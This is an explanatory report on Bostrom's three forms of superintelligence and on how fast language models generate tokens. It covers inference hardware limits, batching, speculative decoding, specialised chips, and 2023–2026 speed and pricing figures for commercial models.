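# Speed, numbers or quality: which superhuman advantage AI scaling is delivering

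## Three ways to be superhuman, and how a language model runs

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work, but the word covers three largely separate advantages. A machine might think much as a capable person does but finish in a minute what takes the person a day. It might think at an ordinary pace but run as a million copies. Or it might reach ideas that no person would reach, even with unlimited time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these possibilities their standard names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Today's leading AI systems are language models, and how such a model runs on its chips largely determines how much speed, how many copies and how much quality a developer can get from the same hardware.

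### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Picture an accountant who is no better than other accountants but gets through a year of tax returns before lunch. Bostrom's own example is a brain emulation, meaning a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes at length, an emulation running at 10,000 times biological speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a fall from table height the sum comes to a little over one hour, but the point stands.)

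A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies, governments and academic disciplines are everyday examples of collective intelligence. No one could run an airline alone, for instance. Bostrom sets a much higher bar for a collective superintelligence, which has to outperform existing organisations as well as any single person. Collectives also tend to be slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can step in at once, but any intelligence the company itself contributed went into its procedures and incentives months or years earlier.

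A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. A dog could not work out a railway timetable even if its brain ran a thousand times faster or it had a thousand other dogs to help.

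The reading-group notes compare the three advantages to baking, where a baker can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones. Speed and numbers both produce more cakes per day, but the difference matters to somebody waiting for one particular cake. Similarly, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Numbers help when a task splits into parts that workers can do at the same time, but the workers then have to communicate, which a single fast mind avoids. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. One objection is that groups bring together different knowledge and habits of thought. The notes reply that one fast system could try varied approaches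 in turn, which seems right if the system already has the knowledge but is less clear if it would have to acquire it.

One system could have all of these advantages. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) even concludes that any AI of fully general ability would already count as superintelligent. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others, but they need not arrive together. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) point out that an AI on restricted hardware could think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Some newer definitions don't specify the form. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, informally describe superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large human organisations. A system could meet that description with very many instances or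 with a few extraordinarily able ones, and the world would look quite different in the two cases.

### How a language model runs

A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. It handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens.

The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Computers run through an enormous quantity of text, compare the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds reward useful answers and correct solutions. Training takes months, and the parameters are fixed at the end. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Training costs far more than running one copy. *Before smart AI,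 there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that anyone who can afford to train a large model therefore also has the hardware to run a great many copies.

To produce one token, the chips run the text so far through the model once, using multiplication and addition to compute a prediction. Many models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The research group Epoch AI estimates two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. In 2025 it guessed that OpenAI's GPT-5 had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take roughly 100 billion to 600 billion operations.

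The chips then add the new token to the text and start another pass. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, which have to happen in order because each token depends on all those before it. (Some systems take a shortcut, where a small model guesses a few tokens ahead and the large one checks them together.) Reading is faster because the whole input, whether a question or a book, is there from the start, so the chips can process its tokens at the same time. A model can therefore take in a long document in seconds and still need minutes to write a long reply. *Before smart AI* suggests that an AI could use this difference by splitting into ten copies, pursuing ten lines of thought, and then having each copy read all ten almost instantly.

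A language model has to produce the tokens of each answer in order, but it can work on many answers at once. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an example in which one pass takes about 20 milliseconds. That limits any single answer to 50 tokens a second, but in the same 20 milliseconds the machine can also advance many other answers by one token each. Serial speed is the number of tokens a second that one running session produces, and throughput is the total across all the sessions that a machine or a fleet serves.

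Each such session is an instance, or copy. It has its own task and context (the text it has received and written so far), but it uses the same parameters as every other instance of that model. If 1,000 people question a chatbot at the same moment, 1,000 instances are running, often several of them from one set of parameters in one machine's memory. These instances have the same abilities and start with the same knowledge, whereas 1,000 newly hired people would differ in both, and each would have taken two decades to raise and educate.

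Early language models began their answer with the first token they produced, and according to MIT News, they often failed at maths problems. Developers have since trained models to reason first, writing out a long stretch of working in which they try an approach, check it, drop it and start again. The model produces these reasoning tokens one pass at a time, using the same computation as for any other tokens. A developer can therefore get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it use more tokens, so quality depends partly on how much computation is used for inference.

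### A human rate of 8 tokens a second

Comparing a model's speed with a person's requires measuring both in the same units. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is a little over 8 tokens a second, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day.

Other choices are just as easy to defend. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, treats 500 words a second as fifty times human thinking speed, which puts a person at 10 words a second. One could also start from something people visibly do, such as reading. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review a century of research on language and the mind and give a figure for that. Converted to tokens, the candidates look like this:

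| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking (*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*) | about 150 | 3.3 | 96,000 |
| Reading non-fiction (Xie and Alanwar) | 238 | 5.3 | 150,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 380 | 8.4 | 240,000 |
| Thinking (Dean) | 600 | 13 | 380,000 |

The spread is only a factor of four, which is small next to the other uncertainties in this subject. More seriously, nobody has measured thought in words a minute, and it is doubtful that anyone could. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others believe. Evidently not all thought consists of words, and the part that does is hard to count. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt told Popular Science that nearly everybody believes they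 talk to themselves in words all the time, that they are mistaken, and that there is no definitive data on how many people have an inner monologue. According to the review *Inner Speech*, inner speech ranges from full sentences to a condensed form with much of the wording missing. It is therefore unclear whether a fragment that stands for a whole argument should count as two words or two hundred.

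Information theory offers a measure that looks more scientific. The researchers Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people get through about 10 bits a second in all of them. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. For a typist, it includes the choice of key but not the force of the keystroke. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves has produced only about five bits, because the measure leaves out the thinking behind the move.

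So the figure of 8 tokens a second for human thought is a convention. It is still useful for measuring growth, because the choice of figure doesn't affect the growth rate. If models become three times faster in a year, they do so whether human thought runs at 5 tokens a second or 13. There is also some evidence that tokens roughly track effort. A team at MIT led by Evelina Fedorenko found that the kinds of problem that take reasoning models the most processing also take people the most time. This supports using tokens to compare hard problems with easy ones, but it doesn't establish how many tokens correspond to a minute of a person's time.

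### What "human-equivalent" means

The exchange rate matters most when someone converts a fleet of chips into a number of workers. A human-equivalent is the AI capacity that does as much work as one full-time person on a stated set of tasks. People tend to leave out the set of tasks.

Estimates of how many human workers AI is equivalent to depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per person per day gives about 80 million human-equivalents. But according to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks it has also timed people on, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. Dividing by those figures instead gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch blended the two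 methods into a headline estimate of 7 million. An older approach, which divides the available computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only around 100,000 for about the same hardware.

These numbers differ by a factor of 800, and much of the gap reflects real differences between tasks. Compared with an estimate based on human thinking time, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a page and many more to debug a program. The same fleet can therefore do the work of a huge number of translators but far fewer programmers, and it can't replace any workers in a job the model cannot do at all. Similarly, pocket calculators can do the long division of millions of clerks but can't manage an office. Epoch notes that its own estimate covers only the tasks that AIs can already perform.

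### One stock of chips, three uses

The chips that run a model can serve any of Bostrom's three forms, but more of one usually means less of another. Dean's forecast works through the example of a 10-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 chips of a design he expected for 2027. If the chips run as many copies as memory allows, they run 440,000 at 45 tokens a second each, around five times the human rate by Epoch's convention. If they are set up for speed, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, about 160 times the human rate. Each copy is then thirty times faster, but total output falls by more than nine tenths, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

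The operator could also use the chips to produce better answers. If every instance reasons for ten times as long before replying, the fleet gives roughly a tenth as many replies. Using a larger model also reduces the number of replies, because each token takes more arithmetic.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending on them and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A tenfold increase might be used for ten times as many copies, longer reasoning, a bigger model or, within limits, faster instances. Which of these has been growing, and by how much?

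## What limits how fast one model can think

Of the three uses for a stock of chips, making one instance faster reaches its limit first. An operator with twice the chips can run twice as many copies. Spreading the model over more chips can also speed up a single copy, but beyond some point each extra chip slows it down. This limit comes from what the chips do during the few milliseconds they take to produce one token.

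### One token, step by step

A chip's arithmetic units can hold very little data, so the chip has to read the model's parameters from separate memory again for every token. It also has to read intermediate results stored for all the earlier tokens. Storing these results avoids recomputing them, but a longer conversation leaves more to read. The chip then performs two operations per active parameter.

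Large models also don't fit on one chip, so several chips split the work of each layer, or stage of the calculation. They have to combine their results before any of them can start the next layer. Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 80 layers. Tokens have to come in order, so the chips must go through every layer for one token before starting on the next token.

On a small device, reading the weights takes up most of the time needed to generate a token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a phone running a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 4 GB when each parameter is stored in half a byte. The phone's memory bandwidth, meaning how fast it can move data from memory to the arithmetic units, is about 77 GB a second. Each token requires reading the whole model, so the phone can generate at most 19 tokens a second,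 and a faster processor wouldn't help.

For larger systems the usual formula is:

time per token = the larger of (compute time, data-movement time) + fixed delays

A chip can fetch the weights for one layer while it is still computing another, so only the longer of the fetching and computing times counts. The fixed delays are the time it takes to start each small program on the chips, pass signals between chips and wait for the slowest chip. Little of that time can overlap with anything else.

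### A trillion-parameter model on 72 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack can read 576 TB a second, so one pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. One user's share of the arithmetic takes less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, since it is 64 billion operations and the rack is rated at 720 quadrillion a second. In theory, then, the user gets about 1,150 tokens a second.

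Real racks are far slower. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design. The predictions fit best when Epoch assumed that memory delivers 30% of its rated bandwidth and that every token carries a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. Under those assumptions, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, which brings the total to 7.9 milliseconds per token and lowers the speed to about 127 tokens a second.

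For a user who has the rack to themselves, even that sum includes too much reading. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters are divided into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. Only 32 billion of the trillion parameters are active for any one token, so the chips need to read just 16 GB:

| | Data read per token | Ideal time | Ideal tokens a second | Time with fitted losses | Tokens a second with fitted losses |
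|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 500 GB | 0.87 ms | 1,150 | 7.9 ms | 127 |
| Active weights only | 16 GB | 0.028 ms | 36,000 | 5.1 ms | 196 |

Cutting memory reads by a factor of 31 raises the realistic speed by only about 50%, because the fixed delay accounts for 98% of the remaining time. Faster memory would therefore barely increase this user's speed.

A single figure of 5 milliseconds is crude, and Epoch AI expects the true delay to vary with the model and how the chips are connected. Still, the figure seems about right here. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives 5.48 milliseconds per token as the fastest benchmark result for Kimi K2.5 on GB300 chips, a newer version of the same hardware. Epoch AI fitted its figure to runs from the same benchmark, InferenceX, so this result isn't an independent check.

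### Sharing the rack

Operators rarely give one user a whole rack. The weights are the same for everybody, so the hardware can read them once for a large batch of users, and each additional user adds only their own stored context and arithmetic. For a text of about 8,500 tokens, Kimi's stored context is roughly 0.28 GB, compared with 500 GB of weights.

In Epoch AI's idealised version, before the fitted losses, batching raises total output far more than it slows each user. Suppose every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 870 users on the rack, each gets around 770 tokens a second, a third less than the 1,150 of the simple calculation, while total output is nearly 600 times higher. Around that point the arithmetic, including the work of reading new users' prompts, becomes the bottleneck. If the operator doubles the batch again, each user's speed halves and total output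 stays the same. Longer texts create this bottleneck with fewer users, at about 130 for 25,000 tokens of input.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the best batch size for the simplest case, a single chip and short texts. This size equals the bytes per parameter times the chip's operations per second, divided by twice its memory bandwidth. For Nvidia's H100, one generation older than the GB200, it is about 300 requests with two-byte parameters. A smaller batch leaves arithmetic units idle, and a larger one makes every user wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

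Measured trade-offs between speed and output are harsher. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes one configuration in which raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut each chip's output about thirtyfold, from 5,900 to 200. This is partly because a small batch has few users to share the fixed delays.

### Why more chips stop helping

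Spreading the model over more chips divides up the reading, but it also means more chips have to exchange results. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, about a microsecond for each hop between chips, and a number of participants that grows with the square root of the total. With an ideal batch, this gives:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + size of weights ÷ (chips × bandwidth per chip)

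The first term grows as chips are added and the second shrinks. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter on H100s, the formula works out as follows:

| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 160 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 80 |

The first and last rows are only illustrations, because one H100 couldn't hold this model, and with hundreds of chips an engineer would choose a wiring pattern with shorter delays. The best number of chips is 26, and would be even if chips were free.

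As a rule of thumb, the number of layers affects speed more than their width does, because each layer adds another set of exchanges. Top speed also falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model ten times larger runs at about a third of the speed. This matches Google's measurements of three versions of its PaLM model on its own chips, where the best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

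When texts are short, speed also rises much less than memory bandwidth. Erdil finds that doubling bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% at most. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) lists a bandwidth of 0.9 TB a second for Nvidia's V100 and 3.3 for the H100, nearly four times as much. Yet in Erdil's more detailed model, the top speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 152 on the H100. Bandwidth matters more for long texts, because the stored context can take more reading than the weights. Each user has their own context, so a bigger batch doesn't reduce the reading needed per user.

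### How high the ceiling is

Erdil's detailed model puts the maximum speed at 122 tokens a second on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly six times larger, and at 215 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Both figures include a speed-up from a small helper model. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) finds much higher limits without a helper. In its limit study, LIMINAL, 128 chips with current memory produce 776 tokens a second for the Llama model and 661 for DeepSeek-V3.

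LIMINAL assumes somewhat better chips than Erdil does, but the larger difference is in the delays. Erdil uses those of Nvidia's standard software, which are at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange plus about 4 microseconds to start each program. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange, based on the fastest links engineers have demonstrated, and leave out software overhead. Erdil is therefore estimating the speed an operator could get from ordinary tools in 2025, while LIMINAL estimates the speed the hardware would permit if engineers eliminated nearly all the waiting.

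Davies and colleagues found that no system with current memory could reach 1,000 tokens a second on these large models with long texts. Memory several times faster would allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second at a context of 128,000 tokens, but beyond that, exchanges between chips take up most of the time and extra bandwidth adds little. They conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens a second would need smaller models, shorter contexts or some way for a model to produce more of its text in parallel. At a human rate of 8 tokens a second, 2,800 is 350 times human speed and 10,000 is 1,250 times.

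### Cutting the delays

Results from 2026 suggest that much of the fixed delay is an engineering problem. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user speeds for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nvidia's modest L4 chip reached 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The paper attributes the H100's gap to the time the host computer takes to launch each small program on the chip. Launching takes up a larger share of the total time when the memory is faster.

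Shan and colleagues describe a software remedy called TileRT. Conventional software starts thousands of small programs one after another, while TileRT runs one long program that stays on the chips until the answer is complete. On a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips running GLM-5.1, a large Chinese open model, TileRT reached 494 tokens a second with short prompts, compared with 256 for the best conventional result. Its speed is still well below the bandwidth limit. TileRT also serves only one request at a time per server, supports only a few models, and needs substantial new work whenever a model's design changes.

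The alternative is to redesign the chip, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, its own inference chip, which is built to keep data close to where it is used and to shorten the waits between chips. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño produces a token of Kimi K2.5 in 1.44 milliseconds, compared with 5.48 on the GB300. OpenAI plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026. If it is as fast in service, the 5-millisecond delay in Epoch AI's model applies to only one generation of hardware, and forecasts shouldn't treat it as a constant.

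Delays can't shrink to nothing, because signals take time to travel and chips have to wait for each other. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that chips exchange small messages while generating text, so how soon a message arrives matters more than how much data the link can carry. Connections between data-centre chips were built mainly for training, where capacity matters more. Using fewer chips, each with more or faster memory, reduces delays because messages make fewer hops.

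### Guessing ahead

The most widely useful trick is speculative decoding, which works because a model can process existing text much faster than it can generate new text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model computes its own probability for each of them in one pass. The system keeps a token if the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's. If the small model gave a token a 60% chance and the large model gives it 30%, the system keeps it half the time. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected set of probabilities.

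The correction makes the output statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone, so the speed-up doesn't reduce quality. The size of the speed-up depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's guesses. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, the average can't exceed five tokens per pass of the large model, however long the drafts are, and the time spent running the small model reduces the gain. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil's model predicts that speed would roughly double, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a similar cost.

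Later systems do a little better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a drafter with 1.93 billion parameters that proposes a whole block of tokens in one pass, and reports that it raises output by a factor of 1.9 to 3.0. Checking drafts takes extra arithmetic, though. This adds little delay when the arithmetic units are waiting for memory, but on a fully loaded rack it takes computing capacity from other users' requests.

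### Memory on the chip

The memory beside a standard AI chip is large but comparatively slow. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq store the model's weights in much faster memory on the chip. A Cerebras processor is an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Shan and colleagues report that it has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB a second, more than 36 times that of the whole 72-chip Nvidia rack. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published their article, says Cerebras offers speeds of thousands of tokens a second.

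The drawback is capacity. Kimi's 500 GB would need at least twelve such wafers, or more than 2,000 of the 230 MB Groq chips that Erdil describes. Once a model is spread over hundreds of chips, they must again spend time exchanging data. Erdil noted that Groq's chips had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but generally served models only two to three times faster than the fastest Nvidia-based provider.

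*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these designs directly. Groq's chip was up to 300 times faster than an H100 on individual operations, but mainly at small scale. When the researchers modelled Llama 3.1 70B across many chips, Groq was among the best options if they assumed communication took no time, but not once they included it. They also found that preparing a program for the newer designs could take up to 5,000 times longer than for ordinary AI chips. Cerebras's machine also drew more power when idle, which makes it a poor purchase for anyone who can't keep it busy.

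Specialised machines also carry a commercial risk. Shan and colleagues observe that an operator ordering them has to guess the mix of fast service for a few users and slow service for many, whereas it can switch ordinary chips between the two as demand changes.

### Fewer and smaller numbers

A developer can also reduce how much the chips have to read, most simply by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits to 8 raises the economical speed from 83 to 99 tokens a second, and going to 4 raises it to 122, while the number of chips falls from 13 to 4. Coarser rounding can make the model less accurate, though. There also isn't much left to gain, because Kimi's weights are already at 4 bits and only two more halvings would bring them to one.

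Mixture-of-experts models reduce the reading by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, activates 8 of its 256 routed experts, so it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, though all of them must stay in memory. The saving disappears as the model serves more users at once, because their tokens go to different experts. If the choices were random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of DeepSeek's experts. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* adds that in these models, which also compress the stored context heavily, the main bottlenecks become the links between chips and uneven load across experts. Sparser models therefore make the delays in Erdil's and LIMINAL's calculations matter more.

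Another possibility is to discard context the model no longer needs. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, trained a model to label its reasoning steps so that the system could delete those the model had finished with. On problems from a difficult US school mathematics competition, this roughly halved the stored context and shortened the total time. Accuracy was slightly higher than when all the context was kept.

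### Writing several parts at once

All these methods shorten the rounds or skip some of them. A more radical approach gives up writing strictly from left to right. In another of Jin's systems, the model marks which parts of its answer don't depend on each other, and the computer writes those parts at the same time. To find the length of a line segment, for example, it can extract the coordinates in one thread and write out the length formula in another, then calculate the result once both are finished.

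Diffusion models take this further by starting with a row of blanks and filling in many positions on each pass, in any order. Jin notes that they struggle to match the quality of ordinary models unless they make many passes, which removes their speed advantage. In his compromise, the model writes a short plan in the usual way and then fills in the planned sections in parallel. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, this gave a better balance of quality and speed than the alternatives he compared.

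How much speed such methods can add depends on the task. They can help more with a travel guide, which has many sections that could be written in any order, than with a long proof, where most steps depend on earlier ones however the chips are arranged. The gains will probably be smallest for long chains of reasoning, where serial speed matters most.

### Models etched into silicon

The highest speeds so far come from building the model into the chip. The Canadian start-up Taalas fixes a model's weights in the transistors themselves, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second for one user, about 2,000 times the human rate. In August 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed to buy the company (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

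That speed was reached with a small model from July 2024 whose parameters had been rounded to fewer bits. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "aggressively quantized", with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit parameters. Each chip can run only the model it was made for. *AMD收购Taalas* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports Taalas's claim that adapting the chip to a new model takes about two months and requires changes to two of its hundred or more layers. It also reports that the second chip is for models of around 20 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need about fifty chips of that capacity, and sending signals between them would again add delay.

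## How fast current models work

The models used for difficult work run far more slowly than Taalas's etched chip. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, produced 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That is about 12 times the human rate of 8.4 tokens a second. Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models for intelligence but 72nd of 73 for time per task. The time a model takes to finish a task depends on how fast it writes, how much it writes and what it has to wait for.

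### Standard speeds since 2023

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, sends the same prompts to every provider's public service several times a day and times the output. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* and Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* republish some of its older readings. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed as 750 tokens a second and as 14 times standard, which implies a standard speed of about 54. All of these are speeds at the ordinary price:

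| Model | Date | Tokens a second | Times the human rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | released November 2023 | 33 | 4 | MEO Advisors |
| GPT-5 Codex | released September 2025 | 195 | 23 | MEO Advisors |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | released December 2025 | 64 | 8 | Dataconomy |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 53 | 6 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 54 | 6 | OpenAI's figures |
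| Claude Fable 5.1 | released September 2026 | 62 | 7 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | released September 2026 | 45 to 71 | 5 to 8 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | released November 2026 | 103 | 12 | Artificial Analysis |

Speed tripled in the three years from GPT-4 Turbo to Fable 5.2, or about 46% a year. If the series ends with the lowest reading for GPT-6 Astra, growth is about 10% a year. Both rates are far below the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The series is also uneven, since most of the models after GPT-5 Codex are slower than it.

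These readings are too rough to show whether standard speed has risen slightly or stayed flat. The GPT-4 Turbo figure comes from a ranking dated June 2026, so it may reflect better hardware than the model had at launch. Readings for a single model also vary. Artificial Analysis measured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at over 280 tokens a second in May 2026, but the June ranking lists it at 222.

The method has also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that until 3 November 2026 the headline speed was the median for prompts of about 10,000 tokens. It is now an average over several kinds of work, including agent tasks with many steps, and it includes the wait before the first token. The firm also used to count every model's tokens with the same software and now accepts each provider's own count. These changes probably explain part of the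 range for GPT-6 Astra. They also make the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 hard to interpret, because including the wait should have lowered the newer figure but the new way of counting could have raised it.

Developers have not used most of their extra computing power to make standard service faster. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the hardware's improvement went into running bigger ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that powerful AI will work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and standard service is still around the bottom of that range.

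### Faster service for the same model

Smaller models passed that range some time ago. In October 2024 Willison demonstrated Meta's Llama 3.1 70B running at 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, about 240 times the human rate. Nakamura (2026) reports in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* that Cerebras's newest machine runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at more than 4,400 tokens a second, or 520 times the human rate. But gpt-oss-120b scores 4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2.

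More recently, a leading model has become available at high speed. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering a few customers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, about 90 times the human rate. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes the model as the company's most intelligent at the time and says it runs on Cerebras hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that it is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Those ratios imply about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8.

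By October OpenAI was also selling an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra, this time on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It generates tokens up to 8 times faster than the standard version, according to Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. At 8 times the readings of 45 to 71 tokens a second, it would generate roughly 360 to 570, or 43 to 68 times the human rate. So high speed no longer requires wafer-sized chips. Harris, who works at Nvidia, credits better inference software, which OpenAI developed partly with its own models. The companies selling these services supplied all of the figures, and "up to" means typical speeds are lower.

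### What speed costs and who can buy it

A customer can now choose how quickly to receive the same model's work. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives these rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra as the company's top model in November 2026:

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of standard |
|---|---|---|
| In the background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| In the background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
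| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard. Any paying developer can use it, but OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide warns that requests may drop back to standard speed, at the standard price, if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Ultrafast is limited to organisations that OpenAI has given access and to eligible plans in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's products for office tasks and programming, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI widened access when it launched GPT-6.2.

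Anthropic sells a similar fast mode for Fable 5.2, also up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, at $80 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists it as available on the company's own platform, in its programming tool Claude Code and on two outside cloud services. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison noted that it cost six times the normal price after a short introductory discount.

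These surcharges are smaller than the hardware trade-off would suggest. In Shan and colleagues' Nvidia example, a tenfold gain in speed per user cut total output about thirtyfold. OpenAI charges six times as much for GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times the speed. Better software may have made the trade-off less severe, or the companies may be accepting lower margins on fast service. OpenAI's temporary half price for GPT-6.2 suggests it is at least partly trying to attract customers.

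A customer who runs a fast model continuously pays more per token and also buys more tokens. An hour of continuous output from GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second costs about $8. At eight times the speed and six times the price per token, an hour costs about $390. That might be worth paying for a company whose website is down, but few people would pay it to have routine paperwork done sooner.

### Faster writing, longer tasks

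Fable 5.2 writes more than twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra but takes more than twice as long to finish a task, because it writes about five times as much. At their highest settings, Fable 5.2 averages 44 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index and Astra averages 19. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens over the whole index, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives 54 million for Astra.

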